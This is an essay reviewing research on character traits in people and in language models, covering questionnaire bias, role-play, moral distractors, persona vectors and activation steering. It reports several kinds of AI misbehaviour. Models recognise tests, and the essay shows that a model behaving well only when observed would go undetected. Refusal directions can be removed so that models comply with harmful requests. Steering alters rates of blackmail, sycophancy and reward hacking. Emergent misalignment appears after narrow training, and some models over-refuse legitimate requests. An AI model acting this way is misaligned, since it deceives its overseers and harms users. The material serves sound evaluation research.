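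Most later psychologists used statistics to look for traits that everyone has to some degree. In the research behind the *Big Five*, now the most popular list of personality traits, people rated how well words such as "fearful" and "fretful" described themselves or others. People rated as more fearful also tended to be rated as more fretful, so the researchers attributed both to an underlying trait, neuroticism. The other four traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

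Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, examine what this reasoning assumes. A *latent variable* is one that nobody observes directly, and the standard interpretation treats it as the common cause of the answers people give. If extraversion is the only reason why liking parties goes with liking people, then among people who are equally extraverted the two should be unrelated. In symbols, with θ for a person's position on the latent variable and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ for the answers:

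> P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ | θ) = P(*x*₁ | θ) × … × P(*x*ₖ | θ)

They argue that the method makes sense only if the latent variable is real. A psychologist who judges that John is more extraverted than Jane may be mistaken, so there must be some fact for her to be mistaken about. This is a good argument against treating the trait as nothing but the test score, but it does not show that the fact concerns a hidden cause. A follower of Ryle can reply that the psychologist may be mistaken about how John and Jane would act in the situations she did not sample.

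That pattern, however, could not be the common cause of the acts that belong to it. Borsboom (2006) makes a similar point about scores computed by adding up answers, where the answers determine the total, not the other way round. The same is true of Buss and Craik's counts of dominant acts.

Angélique Cramer and colleagues propose in *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium* (2012) that the habits grouped under a trait may have no common cause. A woman who likes people goes to parties, where she makes friends, who invite her to more parties. On this view, the habits go together because they cause one another, and "extraversion" is a name for the cluster. Cramer and colleagues compare it to a flock, which forms because birds respond to each other, without anything else steering them.

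If they are right, extraversion is real and lasting, but no single inner state is its causal basis, and the same may be true of honesty. This need not conflict with Lewis's analysis, since the whole arrangement of habits could be the intrinsic property he requires.

### What correlations cannot decide

We cannot tell from correlations between habits which of these accounts is true. For example, three habits might all correlate with one another at 0.2. A common cause could produce this if it correlated with each habit at about 0.45. A network could also produce it if a one-unit increase in any habit directly raised each of the others by about 0.09 units, and if outside influences on the three were equal and independent. In 2016 Joost Kruis and Gunter Maris proved a more general result, that a standard network model for yes-or-no answers is mathematically equivalent to a model with latent common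 causes. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help us choose between two such models, just as the manager could not learn which cashier she had hired from twenty more truthful acts under the camera.

Comparisons between people also provide little evidence about what happens within any one of them. Suppose that 70 per cent of people at a certain level of honesty return a banknote. Each of them might return it seven times out of ten, or seven in ten might always return it and the rest never. A study that tests everybody once cannot distinguish these possibilities. Fleeson's repeated reports suggest that the first is nearer the truth for traits like extraversion, but they do not show what causes a particular act.

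Borsboom and colleagues use Einstein to illustrate the problem. We can say that he would have reached a higher shelf if he had been taller, because we could give him platform shoes and he would reach as far as a taller man. Nobody knows how to do the same with his intelligence. The claim that he would have scored lower on a test if he had been less intelligent may therefore mean only that a less intelligent person would have scored lower. Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?*, granting that the objection makes clear how much the usual models assume. On either view, a psychologist who wants to say that honesty made *this* woman return the money needs evidence about her, not only about how she differs from other people.

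Psychologists still disagree about these models. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) defends latent variables and complains that a prominent colleague had recently compared them to the Easter bunny.

### Evidence from genes and from changed habits

Genetic studies provide a different kind of evidence, because answering a questionnaire cannot change a person's DNA. In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), Ted Schwaba and colleagues combined Big Five data from 46 groups, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people. They found 1,260 genetic variants associated with personality. Common variants accounted for 4.8 to 9.3 per cent of the differences in people's scores on each trait. According to their 2025 preprint, the genetic associations were much the same whether people rated themselves or someone close to them did, and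 comparisons within families gave little sign that a shared upbringing had produced the associations.

This makes it hard to believe that the traits exist only in how people describe themselves. Some of what makes one person more anxious than another was in her from the start. But this does not show that anxiety is a single inner state. A genetic variant might affect a common cause of all the anxious habits, or it might affect one habit, such as sleeping badly, which then leads to the others. Genes can also work through a person's surroundings, for instance by affecting her looks and so how strangers treat her.

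Wilt and colleagues (2012), replying to Cramer, argue that she overlooked theories that place the common cause in the nervous system, between genes and behaviour. Hans Eysenck, for example, suggested in 1967 that introverts avoid noisy company because their brains are more easily aroused. Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012), in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, accept the idea of a network but think it needs organising parts, such as needs and "comparators". A comparator would work like a thermostat, detecting when a woman has less company than she wants and prompting her to phone a friend, accept an invitation or talk to her neighbour. In their proposal, the habits influence one another and also share a cause, which may well be true of many traits.

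A more direct test would be to change a habit. Nathan Hudson and colleagues (2019) offered students weekly challenges to help them change traits they wanted to change. A student who wanted to be more extraverted, for example, might greet a stranger. Over about four months, students who completed more challenges reported more change in the trait, while accepting challenges without completing them did not help. The result fits the network account, but the students chose whether to complete the challenges, and those who did may have been changing already.

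A better experiment would change one habit in people chosen at random and then measure their other habits. Suppose a shy man's sister makes him go to a party every week, and a year later he also chats to strangers on trains. We would expect this if one habit leads to another. But it would not rule out a common cause of both habits, because the parties might have changed that cause too, much as Aristotle thought that a man becomes just by doing just acts.

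## What behavioural tests show about language models

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, changing one detail at a time. This is close to rerunning the shy man's year without the parties to see whether he would still have started chatting to strangers, which nobody can do. In 2025 and 2026, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists used this method to test whether models have lasting traits, and what kind.

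### How a liking for high numbers can look like a trait

Many researchers have given models questionnaires designed for people. A known weakness of these questionnaires is that a respondent who agrees with everything will also agree that he worries a lot. Psychologists therefore mix *forward-keyed* items, such as "I worry about things", with *reverse-keyed* ones, such as "I keep my cool", where agreement lowers the score for the trait.

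Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the two kinds of item to separate a trait from *response bias*, a tendency to prefer one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question is about. They describe the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

> *x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

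Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ*ᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait, and *b*ᵢ is the response bias. *k*ⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is random noise.

Suppose Ruth and Ben answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3 and no noise. Ruth has a trait level of 4 and no bias, so she averages 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 on the forward-keyed items. Ben has a trait level of 3 but a bias of +1, so he also averages 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. They would get the same score on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items. On reverse-keyed items, Ruth averages 3 − 1 + 0 = 2, while Ben still averages 4.

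The trait's distance from the midpoint is half the difference between the two averages, which gives 1 for Ruth and 0 for Ben. The bias is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, which gives 0 for Ruth and 1 for Ben.

Ben's bias works like a mimic because it makes him answer like a worrier, though he is no more of a worrier than average. The bias is part of Ben himself, but a tester can still expose it by reversing the question's wording.

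### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits to 56 models and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model received each item in a new conversation.

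If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on forward-keyed items will score low on reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation *ρ* between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. Under the equation above, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

> (1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, the correlation *ρ* was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which means response bias accounted for 9 per cent of the variation between people and 84 per cent of the variation between models. Over all five traits, the shares were 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. Five of the models chose the same number for every item, but the correlations among models stayed clearly positive without them.

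Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them gambling tasks, in which a tester can detect bias by labelling the risky option A in some problems and B in others. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models looked very consistent, with a standard index of reliability between 0.85 and 0.96. Psychologists would normally take this as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero. A tester could therefore change a model's apparent personality considerably by choosing which items to ask.

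Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open-weight ones on average, but still more than twice as much as the average human profile.

Within one type of questionnaire, this bias keeps much the same size and direction for a given model, so it isn't noise. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones. The bias is therefore itself a disposition, though not the one the questionnaire is named after. Meyer and colleagues don't know what produces it, but they are still justified in attributing it to the models. They doubt that it comes from training models to please users, because that should push all the answers the same way.

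The abstract describes the profiles as artefacts of the instrument, "not properties of the models themselves". That describes the profiles well, but it doesn't show that the models have no traits. If every pane in a warehouse were equally fragile, fragility would account for none of the differences between them. Likewise, if all 56 models were equally agreeable, agreeableness would account for none of the variation between them, and bias could account for nearly all of it.

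The results give this reply only limited support, because the models' estimated trait levels cluster near the middle of the scale, not at the agreeable end. But a score in the middle may just mean that the question doesn't apply. For example, the models are asked about "I like to go to parties", though they have never been to one. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the instruments or the models, and warn against concluding too early that models lack dispositions. They also treat their findings about the proprietary models as descriptive, since ten models are too few for separate statistical tests.

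### Ten models and a hundred thousand words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to find out what remains once the bias has been removed. They asked ten open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how pleasant, how concrete or how moral each word is, and how strongly people associate it with one gender. The models rated each word several times, giving 74.9 million ratings on 14 scales. Kriegmair and Wulff then divided each rating into parts:

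> rating = overall average + consensus about the word + the model's general bias + the model's idiosyncrasy about the word + noise

The *idiosyncrasy* is how far one model departs from the others on a particular word, after allowing for its general tendency to give high or low numbers. It accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for gender. Consensus accounted for 32.1 per cent, and general bias and noise for the remaining half or so. A model's departures on one scale also helped predict its departures on the others, and predicted them better than other models' departures did.

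The reasoning is similar to that of the summer-camp study. These ten models differ from one another in ways that neither noise nor a tendency to choose high numbers can explain. This is compatible with the questionnaire results, which Wulff also helped to produce. Questionnaires written for humans mostly pick up bias in models, but a much larger set of questions, with the bias subtracted, also picks up other differences between them.

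Whether that something deserves to be called character is a separate question. The number a model gives the word "lie", with no context, is poor evidence of whether it would lie to a customer. Kriegmair and Wulff therefore seem too optimistic when they suggest that by rating so many words a model in effect reveals how it would evaluate virtually any situation. They themselves say it is an open question whether the differences persist in context and whether they predict behaviour.

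### Self-descriptions and conduct

Personality questionnaires are useful for people because people's self-descriptions partly match what they do and how others see them. The match seems to be much weaker for language models.

People with more self-control typically take fewer risks, and agreeable people are more inclined to tell others what they want to hear. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared language models' answers to questionnaires about such traits with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking and sycophancy, and found that these associations were weak or absent. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues that used tests of sexism, racism and morality and also found only weak correlations between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour.

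*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with factors chosen for language models, such as responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity, which suggests that the use of human questionnaires is not the only cause. All 25 models rejected deferential descriptions of themselves, differing only in how strongly. For nine models, the study compared these self-descriptions with ratings by people. The two were unrelated or negatively related on every factor except verbosity. Nine models are too few for precise correlations, and human raters make mistakes, but the result is still evidence against relying on a model's self-descriptions to learn about its character.

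A follower of Ryle would not be surprised that a model's self-description can differ from its other behaviour, since Ryle's young chess player can know how to play without being able to recite the rules. Describing oneself is also a kind of behaviour, and a developer can train it separately from the rest. A model that denies being deferential but gives way whenever a user objects still has at least two narrow traits, a tendency to deny deference and a tendency to yield to objections, even though they don't match.

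### Playing a role

Users often ask a model to write as someone else, and its answers to moral questions then change. To measure how much, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire about the importance of avoiding harm and of fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They gave 15 models 100 roles each. In every role, a model answered each of the 30 questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, which makes 30,000 answers per model. Costa and colleagues calculated two figures:

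> robustness = 1 ÷ (average standard deviation of repeated answers to a question in one role)
>
> susceptibility = average standard deviation, between roles, of the mean answers to a question

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, at about 108, while DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models had the lowest, at about 3.3. The gap looks so large partly because robustness is the reciprocal of the standard deviation. The standard deviations were about 0.01 and 0.3 points, and even 0.3 is fairly small on a scale from 0 to 5.

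Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75, so its answers varied about 80 times as much between roles as within one. "Robustness" here means that a model's answers vary little within a role, not that they stay the same when the role changes. In Doris's terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were very stable but not consistent across roles.

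But Costa and colleagues had told the models to play a part, so the change in answers shows only that the models can follow such an instruction. If a model's own conduct changed in the same way when nobody had asked it to play a part, for example because a user had been rude for twenty messages, that would count against its having a lasting moral character. The researchers didn't test this, and they measured answers to a questionnaire, not conduct.

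They also found that a model's developer predicts its robustness almost perfectly, while its size makes no systematic difference. They infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's manner and values. This is plausible, but developers also differ in their data and model designs, and the study included only two models from the most robust family.

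### Foul smells and reworded questions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a situationist-style experiment on language models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story about a picnic or a foul smell, and placed one before a moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run accident. Their result is better evidence about what influences an individual respondent than Isen and Levin's, because Shaw and colleagues could give one model the same choice with and without the story. Isen and Levin could test each telephone user only once, with or without a dime.

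In cases with a clear right answer, unpleasant stories made all four models less likely to choose it. The largest average fall, over 30 per cent, was in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. But pleasant and neutral stories also made Llama choose worse, so some of the fall came from adding any story. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the likelihood of a right choice by an average of little more than 10 per cent, even in the most affected model. GPT-4.1, the only large model, often showed no statistically significant effect in the other tests. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it, and telling it to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help.

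The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, suggests an explanation. After a story about a messy roommate, the reasoning raised the possibility that the experience had put the person in a bad mood and so influenced the decision. If this reasoning produced the answer, the model was predicting what somebody would do, and the story was relevant to that prediction. The answer would then not show what the model itself is disposed to do, just as a novelist who writes that a tired man drives past an accident has not shown that she would do the same.

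In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked instead for contradictions between a model's answers about a single situation. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shop. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three each in the spirit of duty-based, consequentialist and virtue ethics. Three open-weight models answered the questions, and the researchers and an AI system then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs.

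The highest reported contradiction rate, 78 per cent, comes from the dementia scenario under the ethics of duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Adding up the results for all the scenarios and schools gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent.

Even this may be too high. Two versions of the dementia question ask whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" refers to opposite acts. In one version it is the lie, described as a breach of the duty to be truthful. In the other it is telling the truth, described as putting a rule before the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Nokhiz and colleagues also give a worked example in which they count two replies as conflicting, although a thoughtful person could accept both. One reply makes the answer depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm.

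Another of their examples is more convincing. Asked about a remorseful employee, Llama-3.1-8B replied once that dismissal might be the only right option if the company valued strict rules, and another time that the manager must first explore alternatives. A manager who relied on the model would get different advice depending on how he worded the question.

### Lazar's assessment of moral character

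In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic, partly because he looks at more capable models. His research group gave models 1,000 written cases and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features. Adding irrelevant material, including distractors from Shaw and colleagues' study, made little difference, although it badly confused one very small model. The two results are compatible, because noticing that a victim needs help is different from choosing to help, and because three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested were small.

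Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, recognising and understanding moral reasons, from *practical* competence, being disposed to act on them. He also distinguishes *local* competence, reasoning well about one case, from *global* competence, which requires judgements about many cases to fit together.

Lazar thinks models have local analytical competence, at least with written cases. In MoReBench, an earlier study by other researchers, philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and the best models' analyses scored only about 60 to 70 per cent. Lazar objected that nobody knew how well a person would have scored. When his group had models write the criteria instead, as the philosophers had, the models scored as high as 89 per cent. A low score may therefore reflect the test, though writing good marking criteria is very different from behaving well.

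Another study by his group comes closer to measuring conduct, because it looks at whether models help users. Users asked for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, and in control cases they made requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. Grok helped in nearly all of them. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart, though they also refused some requests they should have granted. The control cases make it possible to distinguish good judgement from a general readiness to refuse or to help.

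To test global competence, Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered by how choiceworthy they were. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The models chose repeatedly between each version and various other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a model without post-training. Scores were higher on subjects close to those covered in post-training. Lazar suspects that outside those subjects a model falls back on the mix of characters it learned from its original training text, but his group has not yet tested this.

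On Lazar's account, moral character requires enough understanding to know right from wrong, dispositions to act on that understanding, and a moral outlook coherent enough for both to hold in situations unlike those in training. The evidence that language models meet the first requirement is fairly good, but the evidence for the other two is thin. Lazar suspects that no fundamental obstacle prevents models from meeting them, though the uneven coherence scores give some reason to doubt this prediction. The last requirement matters most for trust, because people want to rely on character in situations where nobody has been able to test it.

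### Tests that a model recognises

Every study so far relies on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, but some models can recognise a test. In the system card (2025), the report released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. Lazar expects the same problem if his group extends its study of unjust rules to more extreme cases.

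The manager's calculation about her cashier shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose a model is either truthful 95 per cent of the time everywhere, or truthful 95 per cent of the time in what it recognises as a test and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If it never recognises a test, three truthful answers multiply the odds in favour of general truthfulness by about 32, as they did for the cashier. If it recognises half of the tests, the less truthful kind of model would pass with a probability of

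> 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625

Each truthful answer then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.625, or about 1.5, so it takes about eight answers to provide the same evidence as before. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, it takes about 49 answers. If it recognises every test, truthful answers provide no evidence. These figures also assume that chance determines whether the model recognises each test. If it always recognises one kind of test, repeating that kind adds no evidence.

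Recognising a test is not evidence of bad character. An honest cashier can notice a camera as easily as a dishonest one, and a model may recognise every test and still behave the same way outside them. But the test results would look the same if the model behaved well only when tested. Testers can make the tests more realistic or examine records of ordinary use to get a better idea of how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Neither method helps much with rare and dangerous situations, because ordinary records seldom contain them and testers may find them hard to stage convincingly.

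### Local traits and their uses

This evidence supports only local attributions. We can say that the GPT models in Lazar's study tended to refuse help with evading rules, whether or not the rules deserved respect, and that Llama-3.2-3B made worse choices after reading an unpleasant story. Ward and colleagues' definition suits such claims because it ties a trait to a range of inputs. The results don't justify calling a model honest, conscientious or compassionate in the global sense, but they don't rule out such traits either, because most of these studies measured ratings and verdicts. None followed the same model's conduct through many kinds of situation in which honesty had a downside.

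A local trait, such as honesty about one subject, is enough for many purposes. A library that wants a model to answer readers' questions about fines honestly can test it on several hundred real questions, including some from angry readers, and doesn't need to know whether it is honest about anything else. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the library should repeat the test.

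Local traits are much less useful to a company that wants to leave a model working unsupervised for days on unfamiliar systems, because the tests may not have covered the situations it will meet. They also explain little. If we say that a model refused a request because it tends to refuse such requests, we learn only that other models might have helped. The model might have refused because it weighed reasons, or because a phrase in the request triggers a refusal regardless of the reasons. Rewording the request would help to separate these possibilities, as would altering the model's inner states to see whether the refusal disappears.

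## What has been found inside language models

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues tested whether they could stop 13 chat models from refusing requests by altering the models' internal states. They compared each model's internal state when it read harmful requests, which it usually refused, with its state when it read harmless ones, and found a consistent difference. When they erased this difference, the models granted most of the harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Unlike rewording a request, these interventions changed something inside the model, between the request and the reply.

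### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to every possible next token.

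These lists of numbers are the model's *activations*. They depend on the text and last only as long as the computation. The *weights*, which determine how each layer changes the lists, stay the same from one conversation to the next unless a developer retrains the model.

A list of numbers can represent a point in space, with one dimension for each number. A *direction* is a list of amounts by which to change those numbers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (5, 2) when a model gives generous answers and (2, 1) when it gives selfish ones. The difference, (3, 1), is a direction from selfish to generous. We measure how far a new activation lies along this direction by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. An activation of (4, 3) scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15, while (1, 4) scores 7, so the first looks more like a generous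 answer. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to predict something from a language model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a well-known example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Their probes then predicted from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

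A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) therefore distinguishes this correlational evidence from the causal evidence researchers get by altering activations. In one experiment it describes, erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

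*Steering* alters activations by adding a direction to them while the model writes:

> new activation = old activation + β × direction

β sets the strength, and a negative β pushes the activation the opposite way. Steering resembles the experiment in which engineers heated tempered panels to vary their stress, because the researcher changes an inner state and then observes what the thing does.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

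Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) describes their design and repeats part of it in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 in total. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for fear, for example, was the average for the fear stories minus the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied during emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

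The resulting vectors formed a pattern much like the one psychologists find in human emotions. They varied most along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, which accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation. The next largest share, about 14 per cent, was along a scale from calm to excited. The emotions' positions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 on the first scale and 0.66 on the second.

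Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude with the vectors. Zare (2026) reports in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that this changed how often the model engaged in blackmail, sycophancy and *reward hacking* (getting a high score without really doing the task). Sofroniew and colleagues call the states "functional emotions" because they influence conduct somewhat as emotions do in people, but do not infer that Claude feels anything.

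Hollowell repeated the story experiment, but not the steering, on Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The two main differences accounted for 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variation, very close to the original figures. The scale of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings. The scale of excitement had a correlation of 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count that result as replicated. Much of the pattern was already present in the numbers that represent individual words before the first layer processes them.

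If a base model represents the emotions and their relations much as Claude does, those representations are not evidence of a temperament. Any model that predicts stories well needs to represent how frightened people differ from angry ones. Zare accepts that even the steering results are compatible with this explanation, since a concept of fear that helps a model predict text will also affect what it writes. But the results still matter for conduct, because if strengthening a concept makes Claude more likely to blackmail somebody, the harm to the victim is much the same even if the model learned that concept from novels.

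Steering has had similar effects in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine models it covers responded in the expected direction. Its effect sizes measure changes in activation. They vary more than a hundredfold between models, mostly because the models' activation spaces have different shapes, so they don't show which model's behaviour changed most. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Choi and Weber used three raters who did not know which way the model had been steered. All three agreed that its tone had shifted as intended. Text steered towards joy remained fluent, but text steered towards anger became garbled swearing.

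### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for character traits, including sycophancy, evil and hallucination (a tendency to make things up). Their method is similar, but the contrast comes from instructions instead of stories. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers have the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtract one set of average activations from the other. The result is a *persona vector*, which they can use to monitor the trait or steer the model.

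Chen and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer trains a model further on a narrow task. Such training sometimes has surprisingly wide effects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors predicted these personality changes and could control them, since adding the vector caused the bad behaviour and subtracting it suppressed it.

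*Where is the Mind?* suggests that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that give access to many kinds of behaviour already stored in the weights. If changing one inner state changes many habits at once, that is some evidence that a trait is a common cause of habits rather than a network of them, a distinction that correlations alone could not establish.

### Generosity and forgiveness in games

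Researchers usually build a persona vector from answers to questions, so it may affect only how a model talks. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether such vectors also affect what a model chooses in situations unlike those used to build them. They had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, respond to 50 everyday moral dilemmas under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. They kept the dilemmas on which the two kinds of response clearly differed, and used the average difference between their activations at layer 20 of 28 as the altruism vector.

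The model then played several games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average. With β at 3, it gave up to $55. Steering also increased what it offered in two other games and changed how it justified its choices. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response with β at −3 and 0.02 times with β at 3.

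The games were not used to build the vector, so these results are better evidence of a trait than a change in answers to more dilemmas would be. However, steering away from altruism had weak effects, and at strengths below −2 it made the model offer more money in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model.

Their vector for forgiveness did worse. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the steered model's responses as sounding more forgiving in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. One was the Trust Game, in which one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. When the other player had previously betrayed it, the heavily steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy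 for the other player's difficulties and stress what it might gain by investing. The ratings alone would have suggested that the vector controlled forgiveness.

Sun and Zhang studied only one small model in single, anonymous games, so their results may not hold for larger models or for longer interactions where reputation matters.

### What steering establishes

Steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations, provides evidence about the causal role of what is inside the model. Sun and Zhang's model gave away more money when a vector was added and the prompt stayed the same, so the vector must have caused the difference. Psychologists can rarely get evidence like this about people, because they have no comparable way to directly change a person's generosity or intelligence.

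But a state that can produce some conduct may not be what usually produces it. A man may give more to charity when drunk, though alcohol has nothing to do with the monthly donations he makes when sober. Strong steering can push activations well outside their normal range. Sun and Zhang found that extreme steering produced choices that did not match the reasons given for them, and occasional switches between English and Chinese. To show that a model ordinarily relies on a state, researchers also need to remove it and see whether the conduct disappears, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. Negative steering had weak and irregular effects on altruism, so it remains unclear whether the model ordinarily relies on the steered state to act altruistically.

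Steering also does not show that a trait has a single basis. A persona vector is an average difference, so the method will produce one vector however many causes the trait has. Suppose a model's altruistic answers are warmer, longer and more attentive to other people's needs than its selfish ones. The vector will contain all three differences, and adding it will change all three. This also weakens the evidence for gateway features, since a vector that changes many habits may represent one cause or several.

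Because the method needs only a description of a trait, it will also return a vector for a trait nobody has ever had, such as being truthful only about food. Obtaining a vector is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait. The evidence comes from testing whether researchers can use the vector to predict or change the model's behavior.

An activation is too brief to be the basis of a lasting trait. It is more like a flash of anger than a bad temper. If a model is disposed to be generous even when it is processing nothing, that disposition would have to depend on something that persists, such as the weights that lead it to produce generous activations in suitable circumstances. Researchers who steer a model change its activations but not its weights, so they learn about a state that helps produce its conduct, but only indirectly about why the model tends to enter that state.

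These experiments don't support the stronger demand for a categorical ground. Adding the altruism vector to a different model would probably do nothing useful, because that model's weights would process the same numbers differently. The vector counts as a vector for altruism because of what it does within one particular network, which is a causal role. The physical structure of the chips that run the model may be categorical, but the experiment should give much the same results on chips of a different design, so it provides no evidence about which structure is needed.

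### From beliefs to traits

Researchers who look for beliefs in language models have faced similar problems. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what we read from the state be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. Accuracy alone is not enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", with impressive success. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes were apparently detecting something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

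*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also believe the two statements joined by "and", in either order. But the readings could be just as coherent if the model instead represented what most Westerners believe. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the state to work in every subject, from geography to arithmetic. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output.

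Use is the easiest criterion to apply to traits, and steering is the obvious way to test it. Zare argues that the emotion experiments establish use only in a weak form, because real fear affects attention, memory and readiness to act, not just a few kinds of misconduct. A state behind honesty should likewise affect more than whether a model's sentences are true. For example, it should make the model more likely to mention a mistake that nobody has noticed.

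Uniformity, the internal counterpart of the consistency that Doris requires of a global trait, carries over too. A direction that affected a model's honesty about money but not about its own errors would be the basis of a local trait at most. However, a global trait could exist without uniformity. Honesty, like elasticity, might have more than one basis, with one state making a model honest about money and another making it honest about its errors. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly because it makes a representation easier to interpret and lets us make predictions in many areas. That is a good reason to look for it, but failing to find it would not show that a model lacks the trait.

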